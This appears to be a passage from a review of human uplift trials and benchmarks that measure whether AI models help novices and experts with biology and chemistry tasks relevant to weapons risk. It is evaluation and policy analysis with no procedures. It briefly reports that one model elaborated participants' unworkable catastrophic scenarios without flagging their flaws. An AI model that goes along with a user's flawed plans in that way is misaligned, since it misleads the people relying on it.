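The trial could quite easily have missed a smaller effect that would still matter for public safety. Hong and colleagues planned it assuming that 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group would succeed, but the actual rates were lower. Given those rates, they calculate that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, which would raise the success rate from 6.6% to about 12%. It had a 73% chance of detecting a tripling, which would raise the rate to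 about 17%.

To get a more precise estimate, the researchers combined the results from all five tasks in a statistical model that allows for differences in task difficulty and participants' skill. They estimate that AI multiplies the success rate on a typical task of this kind by about 1.4 (95% credible interval 0.74 to 2.62). If the model's assumptions are right, the probability that AI helps at all is 85.5%. For completing the core tasks, the same model gives a ratio of 1.32 (interval 0.69 to 2.35).

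The researchers decided on this analysis after the trial, which makes it weaker evidence than the main outcome. But it uses far more of the data, and the upper limit of its interval is well below a fivefold gain, which Vaccaro and colleagues give as an example of an effect large enough to be a safety concern. That conclusion applies to people like these participants, working for eight weeks with models from mid-2025.

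The AI group also tended to make more partial progress. The researchers divided the four tasks after the warm-up into 22 steps, and a larger share of the AI group completed each step except the last step of cloning. These 21 results are weaker evidence than 21 independent results would be, because the same people appear in every comparison and anyone who reached a late step had already completed the earlier ones. In a separate analysis of each task that accounts for how far people got, the estimated probability that AI helped them get further was between 81% and 96%.

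The trial ended too soon to show whether participants who got further would eventually have finished. Someone who reaches a late step in eight weeks may be close to success in twelve, so a longer trial might have found more uplift. But AI may mostly help people past the early obstacles, such as finding a procedure and working out what to request, and leave them stuck at the same difficult step as everyone else.

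### Routine instructions and case-specific advice

The trial's most direct evidence on the hypothesis is the contrast between cell culture and cloning. Both are standard laboratory work with plenty of published instructions. But the procedure for cell culture is much the same whoever does it, so a model could help by giving clear step-by-step instructions, which participants got without much difficulty.

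In the cloning task, participants first had to examine genetic sequences that the researchers supplied and work out which items to use and how to combine them. General methods for this are well documented, but the answer for these sequences was not, and the models often gave wrong answers. The AI group submitted their first requests for materials sooner than the internet group, but their requests were correct about as often.

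Under the four grades of novelty, cell culture is close to repeating a published procedure, while the choice in the cloning task is an adaptation to a new case. The weak form of the hypothesis therefore predicts greater uplift on cell culture. The strong form also fits this pattern, since it predicts that novices gain only in repetition.

This evidence is thin, however. About 12 people in the AI group and 14 in the internet group succeeded at cloning, so the true effect of AI on that task could be positive. Participants chose how to divide their time between tasks and could not start some until they had succeeded at others, which makes it hard to compare AI's effects on different tasks. The trial also included only documented tasks, so it does not measure AI's effect on discovery.

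The trial shows that documentation is not enough for large uplift. Every part of the workflow had been standard practice for years, and the models must have been trained on a great deal of text about it, yet AI did not measurably improve the completion rate. One reason is that the internet group could read the same documentation. More than half of that group succeeded at cell culture without AI, so even perfect advice could not have raised the risk ratio for that task above 1.8.

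The idea that uplift concentrates on digital work fits these results poorly. The models gave useful help with cell culture, which is physical, but bad advice on the choice at the start of cloning, which is entirely computational. The right choice followed from the sequences, so participants could in principle have checked the advice, but they didn't know how. They often discovered a mistake only when their laboratory work failed, if at all.

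### What the transcripts revealed

A November 2026 reanalysis by researchers from RAND and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio casts doubt on the idea that a lack of manual skill explains the AI group's failures in the cloning task. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans) describes how the team went through the group's AI conversations and laboratory notebooks to find out where participants went wrong.

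Of the 77 people in the AI group, 60 requested materials for this task. The original analysis counted 56 of them as having chosen correctly, but many of the 56 had requested several items, only some of which were right, and the notebooks showed that they often used the wrong ones. Only 12 people succeeded, so the original count made it seem that most of the others had failed in the lab work rather than in choosing materials.

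The team therefore looked at what each person used in their last attempt. Twenty-seven people chose the wrong items, and another four chose the right items but the wrong way of combining them. That left 29 people whose choices could have worked.

| Stage of the cloning task | Original analysis | Reanalysis |
|---|---|---|
| Requested materials | 60 | 60 |
| Made a workable choice | 56 | 29 |
| Succeeded | 12 | 12 |
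| Success rate after a workable choice | 21% | 41% |

The success rate in the hands-on part may therefore have been almost twice as high as it first appeared. Rodriguez and colleagues acknowledge that the 41% is probably near the upper limit, because nobody knows how the people who chose badly would have done with the right materials. Those who chose well may also have been more careful or more able in the laboratory.

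Manual skill was still a serious obstacle. Of the 29 people who made a workable choice, 17 failed at the laboratory work. Wrong choices had already eliminated about half the participants who requested materials. These counts cover only the AI group, so they do not show how much AI helped or hindered at either stage.

In the cloning task, much of the models' advice was wrong. Joe Torres, a senior author of the trial, said in *Bio hazards*, a press article about AI and biological weapons, that the models often quickly gave answers that seemed plausible but were wrong. In Bean and colleagues' medical study, by contrast, the models could usually produce the right answer, but people failed to get it from them or to use it.

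Poor elicitation probably played a part too, as these novices often could not get the best performance a model was capable of. Forty per cent of the AI group never uploaded an image, although models can comment on photographs of an experiment. But Hong and colleagues found no sign that people who used the models more, or uploaded more images, did better at cell culture. Between the second and eighth weeks, the AI group became less convinced that the models were helping, while the internet group became more convinced that models would have helped them.

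Rodriguez and colleagues report that models from 2026 no longer make several of the important mistakes that mid-2025 models made. The older models also did much worse when a question was badly written, a serious weakness in a tool for novices. If newer models can give the right advice when a question is vague, users need less skill at writing prompts, and a repeat of the trial might well find more uplift.

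No one has yet tested that prediction with people. The forecasters surveyed by Parry and colleagues expected only a small improvement. After seeing the 2025 results, but long before the reanalysis, their median forecast was that 7% of the AI group would complete the core tasks if Active Site repeated the trial in 2026, rising to 11% in 2030. If better advice had given all 60 people who requested materials a workable choice, and 41% of them had then succeeded, the success rate for cloning would have been about 32% instead of 16%. That calculation is optimistic and covers only one task, and many participants would still have failed at virus production.

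If the contrast between cell culture and cloning came mainly from errors that later models do not make, it reflects the limits of AI in mid-2025 rather than a permanent difference between routine and case-specific work.

Case-specific judgement is still difficult for models, however. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) tested five AI agents on 20 real decisions from drug discovery and genomics laboratories. Each agent received the records available at the time and had to decide what to do next. The records were unlikely to be on the open internet, so the agents probably could not recall the outcome. The best two agents, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, each met about 41% of the grading criteria.

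The agents were good at interpreting earlier experiments but rarely chose the right next one. They did better with one-sentence hints, which suggests that they had the necessary knowledge but failed to apply it. The grading criteria are based on what each laboratory decided, so they may penalize sensible alternatives. Even so, the results suggest that agents can still know a method without judging a particular case well, although this now happens on harder decisions than before.

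### A pilot at Los Alamos

The other public trial is much smaller. In *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, researchers at Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States describe a pilot with ten employees who had never worked in a wet lab. All ten could use the internet, and five could also use OpenAI's o1. They attempted a common three-day laboratory procedure and could restart once if they failed.

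| Outcome | With AI | Internet alone |
|---|---|---|
| Finished on the first attempt | 3 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| Finished within two attempts | 4 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| Laboratory test confirmed the product | 3 of 5 | 2 of 5 |

The AI group did better in all three comparisons, but by only one or two people. Even if AI had no effect, chance would produce a first-attempt result at least this favourable to the AI group about a quarter of the time. Staff also briefly helped participants who got stuck, so the success rates are higher than participants would have achieved alone. That help may have reduced the difference between the groups, because expert advice could make up for not having a chatbot.

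The pilot is more useful for what the researchers saw. In an earlier version of the study, participants used a model that could process images and audio and respond in speech. It often told them to press a red button on equipment that had no red button, which caused a lot of confusion. Its instructions evidently fit laboratory equipment in general, but not the equipment on the bench. This seems to be the same weakness as in the cloning task, where the models got the general method right but the particular case wrong.

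Switching to o1 seemed to solve that problem, but some participants found its answers so long and detailed that reading them slowed the work. Documentation can be hard to use when a novice can't tell which details matter, and a model that passes on too much of it may be less helpful than a short video.

### Trials that keep up with the models

The Active Site trial took more than a year to prepare and run, and the models it used are now well behind the best available. METR, which evaluates AI models and had a researcher among the trial's co-authors, says that four new leading models came out while the participants were still at work. It adds that developers usually have between a few days and a few weeks from the end of training to a model's planned release, which is too short for a trial like this.

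METR therefore suggests running trials about twice a year to check whether quicker tests on models can be trusted. Developers would keep using the quick tests for each release. This plan would work only if a developer could tighten a model's safeguards after a trial found a problem, which is no longer possible once people have downloaded the model's parameters.

Finding people who can organize such a trial is harder than paying for it. Organizing this one took four people more than a year. The trial cost $1.9 million, similar to the $2.9 million that METR gives as the cost of LAB-Bench, a set of biology questions for models.

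The trial also tests only whether AI enables novices to do laboratory work they could not otherwise do. Testing whether AI helps expert teams with new designs would be much harder, because experts are hard to recruit and success is hard to define when nobody has done the task before. So the evidence from trials is likely to remain strongest for documented procedures, even if the greater danger turns out to be elsewhere. Some critics already argue that novices are the wrong group to study.

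METR warns that trials can mislead in either direction. Participants may not have learned to use the models well, and other companies may later build tools that make the same models more helpful. METR therefore wants developers to have safeguards ready before a trial shows they are needed.

### Is tacit knowledge a lasting barrier?

Before the reanalysis, people could read the trial's result as supporting either side of an older dispute. Some researchers think novices will remain unable to make biological weapons because laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge. Others think this barrier is lower than it looks, or that AI is already lowering it.

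The first group argues that people learn laboratory skills from other people. Olvera's *Tacit Knowledge* emphasizes that delicate procedures require muscle memory and sense memory, which people gain through hands-on mentorship, not reading. The University of Cambridge's *Understanding AI-enabled biological threats* describes the move from design to the physical world as a significant bottleneck, because designs still need repeated physical testing. In Collins's classic example, laser builders failed when they had only written articles to work from.

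Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, a professor who recorded oral histories of Cold War bioweapons programmes, adds in *Bio hazards* that anyone who needs a model's help will not know when its advice is bad. This objection does not depend on manual skill, and it fits what happened in the cloning task. But it weakens as the advice improves, because users who are rarely misled have less need to spot mistakes.

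Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, argue that safety assessments create a false sense of security when they rely on tacit knowledge as a barrier. They use the case of a Norwegian extremist who carried out complex chemical work, and earlier efforts to write down how to produce viruses, to identify what makes a technical project succeed. They argue that language models can put these elements of success into words. They then questioned three models from 2024, judged the guidance accurate, and concluded that the models could already guide a motivated user to a biological weapon.

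The trial counts against that conclusion. Its participants had a fully equipped laboratory and better models than the ones Brent and McKelvey tested, yet almost 95% of them failed to complete the core tasks. Experts who judge a conversation can recognize good guidance and know what to ask for, which novices often can't do. But the trial does not refute the claim about motivated users, because its participants were mostly students working four hours a day, and a determined person could spend much longer.

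SecureBio's *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak, October 2026) makes a more limited argument. It objects that people use "tacit knowledge" for everything from handling a pipette to a senior scientist's intuition, and it divides these skills by how long each takes to learn.

| Skill | Time to learn |
|---|---|
| Basic manual techniques | Days with supervision, weeks without |
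| Carrying out a procedure in order and on time | Weeks to months |
| Recognizing common failures | Weeks to months |
| Adjusting a procedure to local conditions | Months to years |
| Diagnosing failures that nobody has documented | Years |

In this list, the skills that take longest to learn are also the least documented. Jia and colleagues accept that expert judgement is a barrier for novices, but argue that the simplest ways to misuse biology require only the basic skills, which are easy to learn from public material. If they are right, a shortage of expert judgement would protect mainly against more ambitious misuse.

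Part of their evidence is that a great many people have learned these skills, including the students who earned 131,500 degrees in biological and biomedical subjects in the United States in 2022. But most of those students had teachers, which the other side considers essential.

The internet group in the Active Site trial is better evidence, because its members had neither teachers nor AI. Of these, 78% succeeded at measuring small volumes and 55% at cell culture, which Hong and colleagues had expected to be hard because people traditionally learn it from a mentor. Five members completed all three core tasks. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single language model, so video demonstrations may replace some of what a mentor would show, perhaps because know-how that is hard to put in writing can be fairly easy to film.

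The later tasks support the other side. Only 12% of the internet group succeeded at virus production and 7% at quantification, even though the researchers supplied the laboratory and its equipment. The trial also left out obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, and it didn't require participants to combine the separate tasks into one continuous process. The trial therefore can't confirm Jia and colleagues' claim, based on the judgement of SecureBio's scientists, that basic skills are enough to cause harm.

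Tacit knowledge also does not explain the pattern of uplift very well. AI helped more with cell culture, which depends on sterile technique and on judging the health of cells by eye, than with the choice at the start of cloning, which required no laboratory skill. The opposite would be expected if a lack of manual skill were the main limit on what AI can do for novices. Still, novices gain much more from AI on written biology tasks than they did in this trial, so the need to work by hand probably accounts for some of the difference.

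## Trials of written biology tasks

AI has helped novices much more with biology questions on a computer than it did with laboratory work in the Active Site trial. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial of 57 novices on eight sets of in silico, or computer-based, tasks. The two trials used models from about the same period, so better AI is unlikely to explain the difference.

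### Fifty-seven novices and eight sets of tasks

Ten of the participants, whose backgrounds included English, film and sociology, answered the written questions over two months. They alternated between working with and without AI, so differences in ability between them should largely cancel out. The other 47 had scientific or technical backgrounds and could program. They did the long coding and design tasks, usually one each, either with or without AI.

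| Task set | What participants did | Tasks | Time limit per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | Chose every correct statement about a laboratory problem | 60 | 1.5 hours |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | Chose every correct statement | 40 | 1.5 hours |
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | Chose every correct statement | 40 | 1.5 hours |
| LAB-Bench | Chose one answer | 28 | 1.5 hours |
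| Humanity's Last Exam | Answered questions at the limit of expert knowledge | 18 | 4 hours |
| World Class Biology | Wrote short answers to research questions | 20 | 6 hours |
| ABC-Bench | Wrote code | 3 | 5 hours |
| Long-Form Virology | Worked through a design problem in six parts | 1 | 13 hours |

In the AI condition, participants could use several leading models, including OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and, from halfway through the trial, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. In the other condition, participants could search the internet but had to avoid AI, including the AI summaries in search results.

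AI raised novices' accuracy from about 5% to just over 17%, after a statistical adjustment for variability. Zhang and colleagues describe the novices with AI as 4.16 times as accurate (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87), but that figure is an odds ratio, and odds are the number of right answers per wrong answer. An accuracy of 5% is odds of 1 to 19, or about 0.053. Multiplying by 4.16 gives odds of 0.22, or an accuracy of about 18%. The ratio of the two accuracies (the risk ratio) is therefore closer to 3.5.

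Strict scoring also makes the ratio larger. In three of the sets, participants got credit only if they chose every correct statement and no wrong ones. If a question has five statements, and someone judges each one correctly 60% of the time without AI and 80% of the time with it, their chance of getting all five right rises from about 8% to 33%. That is a ratio of more than 4, although their judgement of each statement improved by only a third. The researchers also counted how many changes each answer needed to become correct, and participants with AI did better on that measure at every checkpoint. The improvement is therefore real, even if its size depends on the scoring.

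Novices with AI scored higher than experts on three of the four question sets for which expert scores exist. On the Virology Capabilities Test, the novices scored 27.7% and the experts 22.2%. On the molecular biology set, the experts scored higher, with 32.5% to the novices' 25.3%. However, the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question and no AI, while the novices had up to 90 minutes. The comparison therefore does not show that a novice with AI can match an expert with the same amount of time, let alone one who also has AI.

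### Why the models often did better alone

On most of the sets, the best model working alone scored higher than the novices who used AI, so they would have done better by copying its answers. The model scored 49.2% on the molecular biology set, compared with the novices' 25.3%, and 60.5% on LAB-Bench, compared with their 42.2%.

This comparison is slightly unfair to the novices, who could not know which model was best. On the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, the novices scored 41.3%, about the same as the average model (41.1%). The researchers also told the models to find every correct statement, whereas the novices wrote their own prompts. One participant complained that a model looked for the best answers rather than all possible ones.

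Novices also struggled to decide what to believe. In about half of the records from the AI condition, participants expressed doubt about which model was right, and in 83% they mentioned checking a model's output. These figures are approximate because another language model classified the participants' notes. Although checking is usually sensible, a novice may replace a right answer with a wrong one. In these tests, participants who deferred more to the models tended to do better.

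Poor elicitation therefore limited the novices' uplift, which could grow even if the models stayed the same. In the Active Site cloning task, however, trusting the models more would not have helped, because their advice was often wrong.

Humanity's Last Exam was an exception. Novices with AI scored 27.8%, while the best model alone scored 21.1%. Zhang and colleagues take this as a sign that going back and forth with a model is especially useful for open-ended questions. But the set had only 18 questions, so the gap amounts to about one question. A few participants also found some of the questions posted in full online, and the researchers stopped collecting data on that set early.

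These results matter for developers who use a model's own score to estimate what a novice could do with it. Anthropic did this in its May 2025 system card (a report on a model's abilities and safety tests) for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Opus 4 did better than experts on 17 of 33 questions about biological weapons, well below the 27 that would have caused concern. If real novices usually do worse than the model, this method errs on the side of caution.

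### Do the gains track documentation?

The gains varied widely between tasks, as these mean scores show.

| Task | Internet alone | With AI | Ratio | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | 5.1% | 27.7% | 5.4 | +22.6 points |
| One ABC-Bench coding task | 16.7% | 77.8% | 4.7 | +61.1 points |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 10.4% | 41.3% | 4.0 | +30.9 points |
| Long-Form Virology | 58.2% | 53.4% | 0.9 | −4.8 points |

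Long-Form Virology was the only one of the eight sets where AI did not raise scores, even though the researchers gave every participant the published paper on which the task was based. If uplift simply increased with documentation, it should have been large here. Zhang and colleagues suggest that providing the paper turned a literature search into a reading exercise. One participant who worked without AI similarly wrote that a model seemed less necessary for this task because there was little information to find.

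This suggests that much of the uplift on the other sets came from finding and understanding scattered information. It fits the idea that uplift is greatest when information is public but hard to put together, and small once someone has the right document.

Other explanations are possible. The group without AI already scored 58%, so the ratio could not have exceeded about 1.7. Only about 15 people did the task, the researchers accidentally left out part of the instructions, and some models refused to help. The participants' backgrounds are a less likely explanation, because people from the same technical group gained 61 points from AI on the coding task.

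The verifiability explanation fits only some of the results. It correctly predicts a large gain in coding, but AI also multiplied scores on the two multiple-choice sets in the table, where a novice has no quick way to check an answer. Results within ABC-Bench also vary, since AI helped considerably on two of its three coding tasks, but nobody in either condition scored above zero on the third.

Nobody rated how well documented each question was, and the sets differ in format, length and participants, so this is a weak test of the hypothesis. A better test would give the key document to a random half of the participants in both the AI and non-AI groups. The trial also measured little about discovery, because the graders already knew the answers.

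Tests meant to require new analysis can be answered from published work. Anthropic's May 2025 card describes computational biology tasks on which models sometimes scored very highly by searching the literature or recalling it from training. The company concluded that such scores did not reflect the ability it wanted to measure.

### Two trials from 2024

The first two trials of this kind found little or no uplift. Both used models that are now far out of date, and refusals make their results hard to interpret.

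*The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024) describes a RAND exercise in which teams of three researchers played attackers. Each of the 12 main teams had seven weeks, and up to 80 hours per member, to write a plan for one of four scenarios. For each scenario, one team had only the internet, and two others had the internet and a language model, with a different model for each team. Most teams included someone with experience in biology, so the exercise did not mainly test novices.

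Four experts scored each plan from 1 to 9 for biological feasibility, and four others scored it on the same scale for operational feasibility. Because a plan needs both to work, the researchers combined the two scores using the geometric mean, which is the square root of their product. A plan that scored 9 on one and 1 on the other would get 3, whereas an ordinary average would give it 5.

The teams with AI averaged 3.30 and the teams without it 3.52 (p = 0.64). The published statistics imply a margin of error of about one point, so the exercise could easily have missed a useful amount of help. Scores among the four teams without AI ranged from 2.99 to 4.32, a much larger gap than the 0.22 points between the two conditions. Walsh (2024) quotes the researchers as concluding that language models "do not increase the risk" of such an attack, but 12 teams are far too few to support that conclusion.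 The report says that attack planning was beyond the models of summer 2023, and that the study did not measure how far beyond.

One of the two models refused many detailed questions, and most teams that had it said they went back to searching the internet. The other refused less often, but its safeguards still slowed people down. The result therefore doesn't separate the models' knowledge from the effect of their safeguards. Refusals seem to have mattered less for Zhang and colleagues' participants, since about nine in ten records from the AI condition mention no difficulty with safeguards, though participants may not have recorded every refusal.

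Results from three extra teams suggest how much a plan's quality depended on the people who wrote it. Two teams with little experience of biology or language models produced the worst and third-worst of the 15 plans, even though they had AI. The third team, which knew a lot about language models but had no background in biology, produced the best. Mouton and colleagues attribute the biological part of its success mainly to careful reading of published research, not to the model. The experts also scored this team's plan without the formal discussion that lowered the other plans' scores by more than half a point on average.

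The other trial, OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024), involved 50 biologists with PhDs and 50 students. All of them could use the internet, and a randomly chosen half of each group could also use GPT-4. Participants answered five questions about different stages of creating a biological threat, and experts marked the answers out of 10 without knowing who had used AI.

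| Measure (out of 10) | Gain for experts | Gain for students |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | +0.88 | +0.25 |
| Completeness | +0.82 | +0.41 |

None of these differences was statistically significant. Only the experts had a research version of GPT-4 that answered dangerous questions directly, so the students may have gained less than the experts because their version refused more often, rather than because they knew less about the field.

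OpenAI tested access to known information because it judged that the models of the time were best at synthesizing existing text. The company therefore assumed something close to the hypothesis when it designed the trial. It also scored answers for innovation, and found low scores in every group and no sign that AI raised them. This is only weak evidence that AI can't help with new ideas, because participants could complete the tasks with familiar techniques.

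### Anthropic's trials with novices and PhD biologists

Later trials found clearer gains. In 2025, Anthropic gave participants up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only basic internet resources, and the others could also use Claude without its usual safeguards, which largely avoids refusals. Each group had 8 to 10 people, and the consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025). The page lists no such trial for six other developers, including OpenAI, although OpenAI had run its GPT-4 trial the year before.

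Participants who used the Claude 4 models scored much higher and made substantially fewer critical mistakes than the internet group, according to an Anthropic passage reproduced on the website AI for Less Suffering. The gains were largest with Claude Opus 4. Zhang and colleagues, who describe the participants as novices, say the results contributed to Anthropic's decision to apply stricter safeguards to Opus 4. But The Stack reports that Anthropic also found that both Claude 4 models made errors that would have stopped many people from succeeding in practice.

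Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview describes two trials that come close to comparing documented work with new work. The participants were biologists with PhDs, but none had expertise in biological weapons or defence.

In the documented task, participants had 16 hours to write a complete protocol for a difficult virology procedure that other scientists had already published. Graders looked for 18 critical failures, any one of which would make the procedure fail.

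| Who wrote the protocols | Number of participants or runs | Average critical failures |
|---|---|---|
| Biologists with Claude Opus 4.5 (earlier trial) | 10 | 5.6 |
| Biologists with Claude Opus 4.6 | 10 | 6.6 |
| Biologists with Claude Mythos Preview | 12 | 4.3 |
| Claude Mythos Preview as an agent, alone | 5 | 4.0 |

The biologists with Mythos Preview wrote significantly better protocols than a control group of six who had only the internet. This is good evidence that AI can help trained people with a documented task, although the groups were small. The group with the older Opus 4.5 did better than the group with Opus 4.6, perhaps by chance or because the Opus 4.5 group could spread their 16 hours over four days instead of three.

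The agent did about as well as the biologists who used the same model, so having a PhD biologist in charge added little on average. But the best human protocol had two critical failures, while the agent's protocols each had three to five, so some participants evidently added something useful.

In the task closer to new work, ten biologists had up to 16 hours with Mythos Preview to devise a detailed catastrophic scenario. Outside experts judged that no plan was both greatly improved by the model and likely to succeed. They also noticed that the model developed participants' unworkable ideas without pointing out their flaws. Anthropic concluded that the model could help people elaborate plans drawn from the literature but could not reliably identify which approaches would work.

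The two trials fit the weak form of the hypothesis, but they don't measure the difference in uplift between the two tasks. The card describes no control group for the scenario task, so the biologists might have done as badly or worse without AI. The grading standards also differed, because graders could compare a protocol with published work but had to judge a new scenario by whether it seemed feasible.

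These results also predate Anthropic's Mythos 5. In its card for that model, Anthropic still judges that Mythos 5 falls short of its threshold for novel weapons, but calls this judgement much less clear than before. Anthropic thinks that, without safeguards, the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers.

### Why a better plan can still fail

A protocol can improve a great deal and still be useless. The biologists with Mythos Preview avoided an average of 13.7 of the 18 critical failures, or 76%. If a protocol had a 76% chance of avoiding each failure, independently of the others, its chance of avoiding all 18 would be about 0.7% (0.76^18).

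Anthropic would consider an average below 1.8 failures notable. At 1.8, a protocol avoids 90% of the possible failures, and the same calculation gives it about a 15% chance of avoiding them all. Average scores could therefore improve steadily for years while almost no plans became workable, and then a small further improvement could make many of them workable. The real chances are probably somewhat higher, because a careful writer tends to avoid several mistakes at once.

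Anthropic stresses that a large gap remains between writing a protocol that earns a perfect score and carrying it out, because the laboratory work is difficult even for experts. Neither of the 2024 trials included laboratory work, and few novices in the Active Site trial completed the full workflow.

Graders may also give credit for thorough writing. OpenAI pointed out that GPT-4 produced long answers full of relevant details, while people who searched the internet did not always write down everything they found. That could raise the AI group's completeness scores even if both groups knew the same things. In Zhang and colleagues' trial, answers written with AI were also longer, and slightly less clear.

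People who follow a plan may not notice its mistakes. When participants in Zhang and colleagues' study said they were 100% confident, they scored only about 45% with AI and 35% without it. AI made their confidence more accurate, but they were still very overconfident.

### Missing laboratory trials with experts

Researchers have run written trials with novices and with experts, and laboratory trials with novices. No public trial appears to compare experts' wet-lab performance with and without AI.

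This gap makes it hard to predict how written gains would translate to laboratory work. Experts' gains might carry over better than novices', because experts already have the manual skills that many novices lack and are more likely to notice bad advice. But experts already succeed at many standard procedures, so a trial would probably need tasks that are difficult even for them.

A practical first step would be to repeat the Active Site trial with people who have some laboratory training, such as recent biology graduates, using the same low-risk material. To test the hypothesis directly, the same people would need to attempt a published procedure and a problem with no published answer, with a control group for each. Anthropic says it is supporting longer studies of how tacit knowledge and laboratory skills affect the risk.

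## Evidence from chemistry

Companies' risk thresholds often cover chemical and biological weapons together, but nearly all the trials with people concern biology. No public trial appears to have compared hands-on chemistry with and without AI. The evidence on chemistry comes from one large study of written plans, tests of models' knowledge, a few experts' ratings, and two cases in which AI proposed new chemistry.

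Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026), in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, list ten earlier studies with human participants on AI and weapons of mass destruction. Nine were about biology. The tenth, a 2024 Anthropic trial with 30 experts, covered a mix of fields and found no significant uplift. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) mentions internal studies in which novices succeeded at hard laboratory tasks with a model's help, but without giving success rates or specifying whether any of the tasks were chemical.

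### Written plans with and without a model

Gupta and Mohanty of Amazon describe the company's pre-release test of one of its models, which involved 527 people across the chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear fields. The chemical participants had taken at least one college course in chemistry or a related subject but had not finished a degree in any of these subjects. The researchers gave them a scenario that specified the weapon, so they were planning for a known threat and did not have to invent anything.

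In the chemical part, 47 people spent a six-hour day writing a plan with only the internet, and 45 did the same with the model. Another 45 wrote a plan with the internet on the first day, then spent four hours on a second day revising it with the model. Scientists and security specialists rated the plans without knowing who had used AI.

The researchers counted uplift as "material" only if the difference was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons, covered at least 10% of the rating scale, and appeared both when people wrote new plans and when they revised old ones.

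| Field | Plans written or revised with AI | Instruction rated expert-level or better | Material uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical | 90 | 69% | No |
| Biological | 94 | 19% | No |
| Radiological | 78 | 68% | Yes |
| Nuclear | 91 | 26% | No |

The chemical and radiological results show that expert-level instruction is weak evidence of uplift. "Expert-level" means as good as the teaching of someone with a PhD who is used to explaining the subject to beginners. The experts rated the model's instruction almost equally highly in both fields, but only the radiological plans met the criteria for material uplift. Amazon then added safeguards, and the model no longer met the criteria in a retest. The experts rated instruction only for plans made with AI, so plans based on good websites might have scored well too.

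The study found no improvement in the scientific quality of the chemical plans. With 45 new plans made with AI and 92 made without it, a standard test would have about an 80% chance of detecting a difference of half a standard deviation, and correcting for multiple comparisons lowers that chance, so the study could have missed a modest uplift. But it did detect uplift in the radiological groups, which were slightly smaller, so it would probably have detected an equally large effect in chemistry.

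The one sign of uplift in chemistry was in the operational parts of plans, which do not depend on science. Participants who revised their plans with the model improved these parts by almost enough to count as material. However, nobody revised a plan without the model, so the improvement might have come from participants having four more hours and a second look at their own work.

The 10% rule also makes some kinds of uplift hard to detect. The experts gave chemical plans made with AI an average 11% chance of achieving their aim, taking the lowest of the average ratings. If the figure without AI had been 5.5%, the model would have doubled the estimated chance of success, but the difference of 5.5 percentage points would have been too small to count. Gupta and colleagues also compare the 11% with the historical record, in which 11 of 387 chemical plots (about 3%) caused at least 100 casualties,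 but that comparison doesn't measure uplift.

The result fits poorly with both forms of the hypothesis, which predict that AI should help novices with documented tasks. One possible explanation, as in the Active Site trial, is that the internet group could read the same documentation. Six hours of role-play may also be a poor test of what a determined person could do. *STREAM (ChemBio)* warns that incentives may dramatically affect how well participants perform in such studies. Because the study excluded anyone with a chemistry degree, it provides no evidence about whether AI helps experts develop something new.

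### Tests of chemical knowledge

Models have outscored chemists on some written tests for years. Mirza, Alampara and colleagues (2025) built ChemBench, a set of more than 2,700 chemistry questions, and asked 19 chemists to answer a sample of them. OpenAI's o1-preview, a model from 2024, scored almost twice as high as the best chemist. But the models also failed at some basic tasks and were overconfident.

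The AI Security Institute set more than 280 of its own questions in each subject and compared models with people who had PhDs or equivalent experience.

| Test | Experts' score in chemistry | Experts' score in biology |
|---|---|---|
| Open-ended questions | 48% | 38% |
| Troubleshooting experiments | 38% | 44% |

On the open-ended biology questions, the best models of 2025 scored about 60% higher than the experts, which implies a score of roughly 61%. The institute describes chemistry as "quickly catching up". Some of the gap between the two subjects may exist because the chemistry experts did better on their questions than the biology experts did on theirs. A model that scored 61% in both subjects would be 60% above the experts in biology but only 27% above them in chemistry. The institute's most striking troubleshooting result, a score almost 90% above that of experts, appears to be for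 biology.

Models do worse on newer, harder tests. *ChemInsight* (2026), released in November, has 203 questions in 50 bundles. It scores models on the share of questions they answer correctly and on how far they get through a multi-step task. Scores were low on both measures, even though the models tested included eight of the latest reasoning models. The researchers call the performance "unsatisfactory" and note that models are considerably weaker in chemistry than in history or programming.

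That difference is some evidence against the idea that abundant documentation is enough, because chemists have published an enormous amount. Verifiability alone doesn't easily explain it either, since a historical interpretation is no easier to check than the product of a reaction. Perhaps chemistry is harder for models because much of it depends on the three-dimensional structure of molecules, which is hard to describe in text.

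AI models have improved quickly on at least one set of practical problems. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, published in September, reports results on an organic chemistry test that includes predicting a reaction's products, working out a molecule's structure from measurements, and planning how to make a molecule in several steps. Mythos 5.1 scored 69.2%, compared with 64.3% for Mythos 5 and 43.2% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. These tasks require a model to apply general methods to a particular molecule, so they are closer to adaptation than to recall. But the card gives no score for human chemists, so it is hard to say how good 69.2% is.

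None of these tests measures uplift, because the models worked alone. Studies of chemistry teaching are a little closer to how people use AI in practice. *Known Good, Known Bad* (2026) describes a study by West and Franz in which AI-generated laboratory reports were weakest on the details of the particular experiment and on interpreting its data. In another study, only about half of the AI-generated references were real and correctly cited. The weaknesses in the laboratory reports resemble the one in the Active Site cloning task, where models had the general method right but often got the specific case wrong.

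### Three chemists' ratings of Mythos 5.1

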